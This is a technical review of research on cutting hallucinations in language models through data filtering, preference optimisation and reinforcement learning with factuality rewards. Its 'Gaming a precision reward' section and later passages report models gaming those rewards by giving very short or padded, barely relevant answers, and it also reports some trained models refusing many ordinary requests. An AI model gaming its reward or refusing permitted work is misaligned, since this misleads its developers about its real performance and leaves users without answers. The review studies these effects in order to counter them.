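The effect nearly vanished when the new facts were about names that did not resemble real ones. Kaplan and colleagues taught the 1.5-billion-parameter model which country each made-up place was in. Some names recombined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Learning a million facts about realistic names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points, but learning a million about identifiers lowered it by at most four. With 10,000 facts and four sets of names increasingly similar to those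 of real cities, accuracy fell by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points.

Kaplan and colleagues blame interference. A model represents similar names in similar ways, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece. In their simplified model of memory, the change in the score of an answer for a stored place h, after the model learns a new fact about place j, is

change in score = η · (effect on that answer) · ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

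where η is the learning rate and ⟨k_j, k_h⟩ measures how far the model's representations of the two places overlap. For a random identifier the overlap with Milan is small.

Both kinds of name train the model to state a country it had no way of knowing, which counts against the idea that finetuning simply teaches a general habit of guessing. But random identifiers look nothing like place names, so the model might have learned to guess only when it sees a random identifier. The two accounts also explain different errors, since interference explains how a model loses facts it used to know, and guessing explains what it outputs about facts it never knew.

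### Filtering out unknown facts

With short questions and answers, filtering means dropping any question the model can't answer. In Kaplan and colleagues' tests, this preserved known facts better than any other remedy, but the model learned nothing new. Its accuracy on weakly known facts also fell from roughly 16% to about 5%, compared with about 14% after ordinary finetuning.

Longer answers mix known and unknown claims, so the filter has to work inside each answer. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, compared several ways of doing this on 3,468 prompts with crowd-written answers. One, from *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2025), deletes claims to which the base model gives a low probability. Becker and colleagues' own method, Recall Rewrite, quizzes the base model instead:

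1. A stronger model splits the training answer into claims and writes five questions about each factual claim.
2. The base model answers each question twice.
3. A claim counts as known if at least two questions draw an answer that supports it and no more than two draw an answer that contradicts it.
4. The stronger model rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little remains.

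About 79% of the factual claims passed. The table gives results for Qwen 3 4B on 500 biographies and on WildHalu, whose questions cover 500 people, places and other subjects. Roughly half of these subjects have no Wikipedia page.

| Training answers | WildHalu: supported claims | WildHalu: precision | WildHalu: refusals | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: precision | Biographies: refusals |
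|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8,059 | 76.6% | 2 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 4 |
| Low-probability claims deleted | 8,111 | 81.2% | 0 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 6,157 | 84.2% | 55 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 252 |
| Model's own | 7,882 | 73.0% | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 6 |
| Model's own, fact-checked | 7,842 | 80.1% | 1 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 6 |

Deleting low-probability claims seems to offer the best tradeoff. The model stated about as many supported facts as before, while unsupported claims fell by roughly a quarter on WildHalu and a third in the biographies. Recall Rewrite made the model more precise, but the model refused half of the biography requests and stated half as many supported facts in the biographies. Its FActScore on the biographies rose from 34 to 76, but this version of the score counts a refusal as a perfect answer. The model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following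 test, mostly requests for creative writing.

Becker and colleagues then varied only the share of known claims in otherwise matched training answers. Precision on biographies was 51.8% when all the factual claims were known, 39.5% when half were and 39.1% when none were. This is far from the linear relationship that Gekhman and colleagues found, although the answers also contained fewer claims as the known share fell. All three training sets had 302 refusals, but the models refused 214, 13 and 4 biographies respectively. The blind guess may explain this difference, because when the other training answers contain only known facts, unfamiliar questions are paired mainly with refusals.

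### Training on the model's own answers

An easier way to avoid training a model on facts it doesn't know is to have the base model write the training answers itself. FLAME, a 2024 method that also uses preference training, relies on this idea. In Becker and colleagues' comparison, self-written answers brought no gain, and precision fell by two to four points. A base model's answers contain false claims, which finetuning can reinforce.

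Checking the self-written answers against Wikipedia and keeping only the supported claims gave higher precision than ordinary finetuning, but the biographies contained over a quarter fewer supported facts. Deleting low-probability claims from the original answers gave even higher precision and needs no fact-checking.

### Limiting how far the model moves

Filtering doesn't help a developer who finetunes a model to teach it new facts, such as details of a company's products. Kaplan and colleagues therefore kept the unknown facts and restricted the training. The table shows how much Qwen 2.5 1.5B retained and learned at the best setting they found for each penalty and for LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

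| Method | Known facts still right | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay (pulls weights towards zero) | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Penalty for moving away from earlier weights | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| The same, with important weights held more firmly | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| Training the attention layers only | 93.1% | 1.0% |

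Training only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, let the model learn the answer format but almost none of the new facts. This suits developers who want to change a model's style. On the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, training all the attention weights no longer protected known facts, so the researchers had to train only one type of attention weight.

Penalties on the weights recovered at most five points. Making one much stronger raised retention to 86.9% but cut the new facts learned to 44.4%. Self-distillation gave a better balance because it restricts the model's predictions instead of its weights. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model for one epoch on known facts, saved a copy, and then trained on all the facts with the loss

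L = L_task + λ · KL(p_saved ‖ p_current)

The second term is a KL penalty that keeps the model close to the saved copy. Applying it to only the copy's 76 most probable tokens at each step worked as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, while applying it to 76 random tokens gave no protection. The penalty seems to work by keeping the most likely rival answers in their original order.

Self-distillation also kept known-fact accuracy at about 95% in the two larger models, where ordinary finetuning left it at about 85%. After five epochs on Alpaca, self-distillation ended at 85%, compared with 80% for ordinary finetuning. However, the "new facts learned" column counts correct answers to the training questions, so it doesn't show whether the model can use a new fact when asked about it in another way.

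## Preference optimisation for factuality

Supervised finetuning gives a model answers to imitate but no examples of what to avoid. Preference optimisation trains on pairs of answers, so it can make true answers more probable and false ones less probable. Whether this reduces hallucination depends on how developers decide which answer in each pair is better.

### The DPO loss

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced the most widely used version in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). For a single pair of answers, the DPO loss is

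L = −log σ(β · m), with m = log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

The terms are:

- x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer (the "winner") and y_l the rejected one (the "loser").
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer y, which is the product of its token probabilities.
- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under a frozen copy of the model from before this training.
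- β is a positive constant. A higher β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Each logarithm in m measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of one answer. At the start both are zero, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 3. Then m is 5 and the loss falls to 0.47. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so it also falls when both answers become less probable, if the log-probability of the rejected one drops more.

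*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows where the formula comes from. Suppose a scorer gives each answer a reward r(x, y), and training maximises the average reward minus a KL penalty of weight β. The best possible model is then

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β · log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x). The last step uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula in which a judge prefers y_w with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). Both answers share the same Z(x), which cancels, and what remains is the DPO loss. Developers therefore need no separate reward model, and the frozen copy serves as the KL anchor.

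### Why ordinary preferences can reward falsehoods

The DPO loss does not measure whether a response is true. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question about the capital of Australia in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*. A human judge may prefer a confident sentence about Sydney, the country's largest and most iconic city, to the bare answer "Canberra", in which case DPO makes "Sydney" more probable.

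Detail can mislead a judge that doesn't check facts in the same way. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) finetuned Llama 2 70B on human-written answers and then ran DPO on pairs chosen for how well they followed instructions, with the model itself as the judge. An automatic evaluator based on GPT-4 preferred the result to the earlier model 73% of the time. Answers to general instructions became 64% longer. In biographies, the average number of correct claims rose from 21.1 to 24.6, but the average number of false ones rose from 26.8 to 35.0. The damage was smaller on FAVA, a set of open-ended requests for information, where the model added about seven correct claims per answer and only one false one.

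Chaduvula and colleagues found that ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five open models and lowered it in two others. However, they had rebalanced their training pairs according to which answers were factual, so the set may contain more pairs whose preferred answer is false than ordinary preference data does.

### FactTune

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, kept the DPO loss and replaced the judge. Their method, FactTune, works in five steps:

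1. The model writes several answers to each prompt at a temperature of 1: ten for each biography and six for each medical question.
2. GPT-3.5 splits every answer into atomic claims.
3. Software scores the claims. In the version called FactTune-FS, a small finetuned model checks them against Wikipedia, and an answer's score is its factual precision, as in FActScore. In FactTune-MC, which needs no reference text, GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question and the base model answers it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of samples that give the most common answer, and the answer's score is the average over its claims.
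4. For every two answers to the same prompt, the one with the higher score becomes the preferred answer. Ties drop out.
5. The developers finetune the model on all the sampled answers, then train it on the pairs with DPO.

Ten answers make 45 pairs, so the 288 people in the biography training set yield up to 12,960 pairs without any human labels.

FactTune-MC scores a claim by how often the base model gives its most common answer on that subject, even if the claim gives a different answer. Suppose the base model gives 1955 as Yo-Yo Ma's year of birth in 14 of 20 samples. A biography that mentions his year of birth then receives 0.7 for that claim whether it says 1955 or 1953. The score therefore rewards the model for bringing up subjects on which it answers consistently, whether or not that answer is correct.

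Tian and colleagues used 463 well-known people and 295 medical conditions, keeping 125 people and 100 conditions for testing. The table gives the average number of claims per answer for two 7-billion-parameter models. It includes DoLa, the decoding method that subtracts an earlier layer's predictions.

| Model and method | Biographies: correct | Biographies: incorrect | Medical: correct | Medical: incorrect |
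|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, finetuned only | 13.5 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Llama 1, DoLa | 12.4 | 4.7 | 9.2 | 5.6 |
| Llama 1, FactTune-FS | 14.5 | 3.7 | 12.6 | 4.2 |
| Llama 1, FactTune-MC | 9.7 | 2.4 | 11.5 | 5.6 |
| Llama 2, finetuned only | 13.5 | 6.5 | 10.7 | 6.2 |
| Llama 2, DoLa | 13.3 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 6.1 |
| Llama 2, FactTune-FS | 19.3 | 2.8 | 13.3 | 3.0 |
| Llama 2, FactTune-MC | 11.7 | 3.5 | 12.9 | 5.3 |

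With FactTune-FS, which checks claims against Wikipedia, both models made more correct claims and fewer false ones on both tasks, so the gain did not come from saying less. FactTune-MC, which uses no reference text, did the same for medical questions but not for biographies. Llama 1's biographies reached almost the same precision with either version (81% and 82%), but FactTune-MC dropped nearly four correct claims per biography, while FactTune-FS added one.

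FactTune-FS beat DoLa in every comparison. Adding DoLa to it raised precision by another two to four points in three of four cases and lowered it slightly in the fourth. One drawback was style, as GPT-4 judged the FactTune-FS answers more fluent than the finetuned model's in only a third of cases.

Gains were smaller when Tian and colleagues started from Llama 2 Chat, which had already been through preference training. Incorrect claims per biography fell from 6.3 to 4.4, and correct claims fell from 21.4 to 20.0. The abstract reports larger error reductions, 53% for biographies and 50% for medical answers, but these compare Llama 2 Chat with a model tuned from the base version. The 53% also appears to be a mistake. The error rate in biographies was 22.6% for Llama 2 Chat and 12.0% for the tuned model, which is a 47% reduction, with 53% of the error rate remaining.

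### When the shorter answer wins

FactTune-FS ranks answers by factual precision and so, like FActScore, can favour the shorter one. Suppose a model writes two biographies of the same person:

| | Claims | Correct | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long biography | 20 | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| Short biography | 8 | 7 | 1 | 87.5% |

FactTune ranks the short biography higher, although it has nine fewer correct claims than the long one and only three fewer false ones. If the score were instead the number of correct claims minus the number of false ones, the long biography would score 12 and the short one 6. The short biography would rank higher only if a false claim counted more than three times as much as a correct one.

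DPO then treats each biography as a unit, so training lowers the probability of the long biography, including its 16 correct claims, and raises the probability of the short one, including its false claim. The counts of correct claims still rose in FactTune-FS, perhaps because the sampled answers were all short paragraphs and differed more in accuracy than in length.

### FLAME: factuality alongside other instructions

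FactTune trains on one kind of request at a time, but a general assistant must also write stories, where checking facts makes little sense. In FLAME, Lin and colleagues had the model sort instructions by whether they need a factual answer. They then changed both stages of post-training.

In the finetuning stage, the model learns from human-written answers to non-factual instructions. For factual instructions, it learns from the base model's own answers, to avoid the harm from unfamiliar facts. The DPO stage applies the usual loss to two sets of answer pairs. One set ranks answers by how well they follow the instruction. The other covers only factual instructions and pairs the sampled answers with the highest and lowest shares of correct claims, as judged by a checker that looks up reference texts. Lin and colleagues discard a factuality pair if its two answers differ by more than half a point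 in instruction following, on a five-point scale.

The table shows the results for Llama 2 70B. The second column is the share of general instructions on which the GPT-4-based evaluator preferred the model's answer to ordinary DPO's, and the rest are average numbers of claims.

| Training | Preferred to ordinary DPO | Biographies: correct | Biographies: false | FAVA: correct | FAVA: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
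| Finetuning only | 27% | 21.1 | 26.8 | 21.2 | 25.8 |
| Ordinary DPO | 50% | 24.6 | 35.0 | 28.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO on factuality pairs only | 41% | 19.8 | 23.9 | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| FLAME | 51% | 25.9 | 28.5 | 29.0 | 22.2 |

Training on factuality pairs alone cut false claims the most, but the model also made fewer correct claims and followed instructions less well. With both sets of pairs and the changed finetuning stage, the model made slightly more correct claims than with ordinary DPO and clearly fewer false ones. Its biographies still contained more false claims than correct ones, and slightly more false claims than before any DPO. Lin and colleagues read some of the output and noticed that the model wrote less about obscure people.

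An earlier experiment in the same paper compared two sources of preferred answers for training Llama 2 7B. The base model's biographies had a factual precision of 39.1%, which rose to 55.4% when the model was given retrieved documents. Lin and colleagues paired these document-backed answers, as the preferred ones, with rejected answers that the model had written unaided. After DPO on these pairs, the model's precision fell to 23.5%, and the number of false claims per biography rose from 22 to 35. When they instead built the pairs by ranking the model's own unaided answers by FActScore, precision rose to 41.6%. The first set of pairs probably taught the model to supply the sort of detail it could only have got from a document.

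### Mask-DPO: learning from single sentences

DPO spreads praise and blame over whole answers, as in the invented pair of biographies. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, restrict it to the sentences that deserve it. An annotator model called ANAH-v2 labels every sentence of every sampled answer as correct or false. The answer with the highest share of correct sentences becomes the preferred one, and the answer with the lowest share becomes the rejected one. The loss then leaves out the false sentences in the preferred answer and the correct sentences in the rejected one:

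L = −log σ( β · Σ_(correct s in y_w) log [π_θ(s) / π_ref(s)] − β · Σ_(false s in y_l) log [π_θ(s) / π_ref(s)] )

Here π(s) is the probability of sentence s given the prompt and the preceding sentences. If each claim in the two biographies were a separate sentence, Mask-DPO would reinforce the seven correct sentences in the short one, suppress the four false sentences in the long one, and do neither to the other 17.

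Gu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 8,046 questions and tested it on 177 others about different topics. According to ANAH-v2, the share of correct sentences rose from 49.2% to 77.5%, while DPO without the mask reached 68.4%. Across the test, false sentences fell from 476 to 161 and correct ones rose from 461 to 548.

But ANAH-v2 was also used to choose the training pairs. On the same test, the score from FActScore, an independent measure, rose from 19.4% to 25.6% (23.4% for DPO without the mask), about a fifth of the gain measured with ANAH-v2. The average answer contained 5.9 correct claims both before and after training, while false claims fell from 21.3 to 18.6.

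The model also wrote biographies, a task it had not trained on:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Correct claims | False claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.8 | 31.6 | 30.3% |
| FactTune | 15.9 | 24.0 | 38.0% |
| Mask-DPO | 12.2 | 15.2 | 39.4% |

Gu and colleagues point out that 39.4% is close to the 40.5% of Llama 3.1 70B, but the larger model makes 23.6 correct claims per biography, nearly twice as many. Mask-DPO removed half of the false claims and more than a quarter of the correct ones. The mask does not penalise correct sentences, but a model that has learned to avoid doubtful sentences can still stop sooner.

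They also argue that training changed the model's knowledge rather than how often it produces knowledge it already had. As evidence, they sampled up to 256 answers to each question and kept the best. The share of correct sentences reached 81.0% for the original model and 94.1% for the trained one, so extra sampling did not close the gap. This is weak support, because ANAH-v2 also picked and graded those answers, and short answers can score high more easily on this measure.

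Two further experiments are useful for building such a dataset. When trained on a third of the questions, the model scored 69.0% if the questions covered all 2,682 topics once each and 65.0% if they covered 894 topics three times each. When the model had a reference document in its prompt for the preferred answers but not for the rejected ones, training lowered its score to 39.4%, which agrees with the FLAME experiment.

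### F-DPO: correcting the order of existing pairs

Chaduvula and colleagues propose F-DPO for developers who want to correct a large preference dataset they already have instead of building a new one. They took pairs from Skywork, a public preference dataset, and had GPT-4o-mini label each answer as factual (h = 0) or hallucinated (h = 1). To create more contrasts, they also had a model insert plausible errors into correct answers. The final dataset has 45,000 pairs.

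| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | What F-DPO does |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Factual | Ordinary DPO |
| Hallucinated | Hallucinated | Ordinary DPO |
| Factual | Hallucinated | Adds a margin |
| Hallucinated | Factual | Swaps the answers, then adds a margin |

In the Australian example, the swap makes "Canberra" the preferred answer. The loss becomes

L = −log σ( β · (m − λ · Δh) ), with Δh = h_l − h_w

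where m is the same difference as in ordinary DPO, and λ is the size of the margin. After the swap, Δh is 1 when only the preferred answer is factual and 0 otherwise.

The main experiments set λ to 100. In ordinary DPO, a pair's effect on the model shrinks as m grows. If β is 0.1, the effect falls to 5% of its maximum by the time m reaches 30. With the margin, it is still 99.9% of the maximum at that point and falls to half only when m reaches 100. The factual pairs therefore dominate training, and they can move the model further from the frozen copy than ordinary DPO would.

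GPT-4o-mini then scored each trained model's answers out of ten. The hallucination rate is the share of answers that scored below five.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
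| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |

F-DPO beat ordinary DPO on all seven models. Compared with the untrained versions, Gemma 2 2B got worse and Gemma 2 9B barely changed, although the abstract claims a consistent improvement. On Qwen2.5 14B, swapping alone reduced ordinary DPO's hallucination rate from 8.0% to 3.6%, and the margin alone reduced it to 3.2%. These scores are for whole answers, without counts of correct and false claims, so they cannot show whether the models stated more or fewer facts.

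As an outside test, Chaduvula and colleagues ran Qwen2.5 14B on 500 TruthfulQA questions. MC1, the share on which the model ranks the best answer first, rose from 0.500 to 0.585, or about 42 more questions. Ordinary DPO lowered it to 0.472. When the model wrote its own answers, their word overlap with the reference answers fell slightly, which the researchers attribute to more cautious and concise writing. A model trained to tell plausible errors from correct answers might also pick up the wording cues that give away many of the correct options. Oddly, each of the seven versions of the model has the same score on MC1 as on MC3, which is supposed to measure something different.

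### Outside the training domain

*Direct Preference Optimization* left open how well the method generalises to prompts unlike those in training. Tian and colleagues ran a simple test of this with Llama 2 Chat. Training on medical questions raised the precision of its biographies from 77.4% to 79.6%, compared with 82.1% after training on biographies. Training on biographies raised the precision of its medical answers from 61.9% to 63.5%, compared with 66.7% after training on medical questions. In both cases, training on the other topic produced between a third and a half of the gain from training on the same topic.

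Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a wider range of tests in *Beyond Under-Alignment* and got worse results. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B on about 2,700 pairs of biographies each, ranked by FActScore, using DPO and four related algorithms. Four of the five algorithms made Llama 3's biographies more factual. The improvement was minimal on FAVA's open-ended requests. Performance fell on 946 short factual questions and on 986 questions with a false premise, such as one that assumes someone received an award they never did. The largest drop was 8.47%.

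Yuan and colleagues considered that training might have changed the model too little outside biographies ("under-alignment") or taught it irrelevant habits, such as vagueness ("over-alignment"). To decide between these explanations, they fed each of the trained model's answers back into the original model and checked how each token's rank had changed. Tokens with a changed rank were about a third as common on FAVA as in biographies, so they concluded that the problem was under-alignment.

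That conclusion fits FAVA, where the scores hardly changed. It doesn't explain why the models got worse on short questions and false premises, which the token analysis did not cover. Training on biographies may mostly teach a model which claims to leave out. That would help in any long answer, including the biographies in the Mask-DPO test, but not on short questions, where the answer is a single fact and there is nothing to omit.

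Their remedy, called APEFT, adds training pairs about single facts:

1. ChatGPT splits both answers in each biography pair into atomic facts.
2. The model judges repeatedly, at a temperature of 1, whether each fact is true or false.
3. The researchers keep the facts that the model judges correctly in some samples but not in all.
4. For each of these facts, a correct judgement becomes the preferred answer and an incorrect one the rejected answer.

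If a model accepts "Tom Cruise was born in 1962" in seven samples out of ten, for example, the preference pair teaches it to accept the statement consistently. Facts that it always or never judges correctly produce no pairs. Yuan and colleagues added 2,063 such pairs to the biographies and report an average improvement of 3.45% across the biography test and the other three tests. The gain is modest, and the biography test has only 44 prompts. The new pairs train the model to judge statements rather than write them, so they improve its own answers only if that skill carries over to writing.

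### Automatic judges and human raters

Nearly all of these results rest on automatic judges, and in several cases the same judge chose the training pairs.

| Method | Judge for the factuality pairs | Judge for the main results | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactTune | FActScore, or the model's own consistency | FActScore | 25 answers per model |
| FLAME | A fact-checker with retrieval | FActScore and GPT-4 | None in the main results |
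| Mask-DPO | ANAH-v2 | ANAH-v2 and FActScore | None in the main results |
| F-DPO | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini and TruthfulQA | A sample, to test the judge |
| APEFT | FActScore, and the model's judgements of single facts | FActScore and question sets | None in the main results |

Only Tian and colleagues had people compare answers from before and after training. They gave paid raters the relevant Wikipedia article and asked them to count the facts and errors in answers from Llama 1. The raters found that accuracy rose from 58% to 85% in biographies and from 66% to 84% in medical answers. For the same material, FActScore rose from 67% to 92% in biographies and from 53% to 81% in medical answers. The raters therefore confirmed a large improvement, though they found a smaller gain in medical answers than FActScore did. The paper's 2023 preprint reports the same figures but used smaller datasets,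 so the raters probably saw answers from earlier versions of the models.

For F-DPO, Chaduvula and colleagues report a correlation of 0.8 between GPT-4o-mini's scores and human annotations. This suggests that GPT-4o-mini ranks answers much as people do, but human annotators might not find the same drop in Qwen3 8B's hallucination rate, from 42% to 8%.

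## Reinforcement learning with factuality rewards

DPO usually trains on answers that developers sampled once, before training. As the model changes, it would no longer write those answers. In the reinforcement learning covered here, the model writes fresh answers at every step, and an automatic checker scores them. The checker's mistakes matter more than in DPO, because if the model happens to produce a kind of answer that the checker overrates, training makes such answers more common.

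### Sampling, checking and updating

Each training step has four parts:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, usually four to eight.
2. The checker compares the claims in each answer with web pages or other reference texts.
3. A formula turns the result into one number per answer, the reward.
4. An update makes the high-reward answers more probable, within the limits of a KL anchor.

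Most of these methods use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematics. GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group. If answer i earns the reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_n)) / std(r_1, …, r_n)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the reward is factual precision and the model writes four biographies of the same person:

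| Biography | True claims | All claims | Precision | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 100% | +1.26 |
| B | 18 | 20 | 90% | +0.63 |
| C | 14 | 20 | 70% | −0.63 |
| D | 12 | 20 | 60% | −1.26 |

For each token of an answer, training then maximises

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · (q − log q − 1)

Here ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip function limits ρ to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, there is no further gain from raising the probability of a token in a good answer once it has risen by 20%. The last term is the KL anchor, in which q is the token's probability under the starting model divided by its current probability. This term is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they diverge, and β sets its weight.

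### Gaming a precision reward

As in FactTune's ranking, the shorter biography ranks first. A has the largest advantage with only five true claims, while B has 18. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewarded only answers without unsupported sentences, and a DeepSeek model's answers shrank sharply within a few training steps.

A model can also raise its precision by padding a response with obvious truths. Adding five to biography C would raise its precision from 70% to 76%, with the same six false claims. Rewarding the number of true claims strengthens the incentive to pad. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) asked an early version of their model who Leon Wildes is. The response identified him as an immigration attorney, stated that details of his work were not readily available, and continued with many correct facts about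 immigration law.

### Precision, detail and relevance

To prevent such answers, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, most of them at Meta, designed a reward with three parts:

r = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W

F is the number of supported claims, and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The counts come from VeriScore, which works much like FActScore but searches Google for evidence instead of Wikipedia.

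The base model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and Llama 4 wrote the 7,000 training questions. The researchers first did supervised finetuning on 3,000 of them. The model reasoned and answered ten times per question, and they kept the most precise attempt. They then ran GRPO on the other 4,000 questions, with four answers per question and without dividing the advantage by the standard deviation. A DPO baseline used the same 4,000 questions and paired answers of similar length. The table gives averages over six sets of fact-seeking questions, and GPT-4o judged preference.

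| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Supervised finetuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Finetuning, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Finetuning, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

GRPO was only slightly more precise than DPO, but its answers contained more supported claims and had a higher GPT-4o preference rate. Compared with the model before training, GRPO cut unsupported claims from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer and increased the number of supported claims. The only check on general ability was the preference rate on these same questions, which does not measure skill in mathematics or coding.

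The abstract describes a reward for precision, detail and relevance together, but the model in the table had λ set to 0 and so received no separate reward for detail. The paper's comparison of rewards shows why:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
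| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The second row has the highest precision and more supported claims than any row except the last, but GPT-4o rated its answers lowest. The researchers found these answers full of general statements that were barely relevant to the question. Counting supported claims alongside precision helps detect short answers but not this kind of padding.

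Rewarding precision alone did not shorten the answers here. One possible reason is the 1 that the researchers added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. With it, biography A scores 5/6, or 0.83, and biography B scores 18/21, or 0.86, so the longer biography scores higher.

### An all-or-nothing reward

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a simpler reward. An answer gets 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between it and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. If the verifier catches every false claim, only biography A gets a 1. A then has an advantage of +1.73 and the other three have −0.58 each, so B does no better than D.

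Rewarding an answer only when all its claims are true seems to encourage short answers even more. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, a biography with five claims passes 77% of the time and one with twenty claims only 36%. But padding no longer raises the reward, because extra true claims can't make up for a false one. Only the KL anchor then keeps the model from saying too little.

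The researchers took their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and saved up to ten web pages for each prompt in advance. During training, a search picks eight passages from these pages, and Qwen3-32B checks the whole answer against them. It accepts claims that the passages don't mention, and it also accepts "I don't know". The table shows the results for Qwen3 8B. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model, and the last column averages ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding.

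| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | AlpacaEval | Ten skills tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Supervised finetuning | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| RL, general quality judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| RL, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| RL, all-or-nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

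With the smaller Qwen3 4B, false claims fell from 66.2% to 37.7%, and the average skills score fell from 58.7 to 58.2. The VeriScore version appears to lack the relevance term that protected answer quality in the Meta experiment, so its low AlpacaEval score does not show how well the Meta reward would perform.

In biographies, the 8B model went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims it dropped were false.

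On short questions, the model improved by declining to answer more often. On PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. This is a drop of 44.4 percentage points, or 62%, though the abstract calls it "44.4% fewer". The trained model declined to answer 55% of the questions, and its correct answers fell from about 20% to 18%. When the instructions required an answer, accuracy was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after. Training left the model's knowledge about the same but made it better at choosing which questions to answer.

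With the anchor's weight, β, at 0.001, one model earned its reward by giving short, uninformative answers. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The model was presumably the 4B one, because the main 8B run used 0.001 without this problem. The researchers also stopped training whenever a skills test score fell by more than 10%. This should have helped every version, but the VeriScore model still lost 23% on AlpacaEval.

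### Tests from 2026

Wang and colleagues tried a stricter all-or-nothing reward, in which an answer fails if any sentence lacks support, even if nothing contradicts it. As a remedy for thin answers, they had two frontier models write a checklist for each question, with required and optional points. Their mixed reward is

r = 0.5 · G + 0.4 · C + 0.1 · W

where G is 1 for a fully supported answer and 0 otherwise, C is the score for covering the checklist, and W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's. An answer with one unsupported sentence can therefore still earn up to half of the reward.

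| Model and reward | Fully supported answers | Checklist score | Claims per answer | Creative writing, wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 21% | 46% | 16.0 | 21% |
| All-or-nothing | 41% | 33% | 11.7 | 11% |
| Checklist only | 10% | 55% | 36.0 | 38% |
| Mixed | 27% | 50% | 24.9 | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B, untrained | 21% | 36% | 19.4 | 5% |
| All-or-nothing | 51% | 16% | 8.6 | 2% |
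| Checklist only | 15% | 53% | 34.5 | 6% |
| Mixed | 38% | 46% | 17.8 | 6% |

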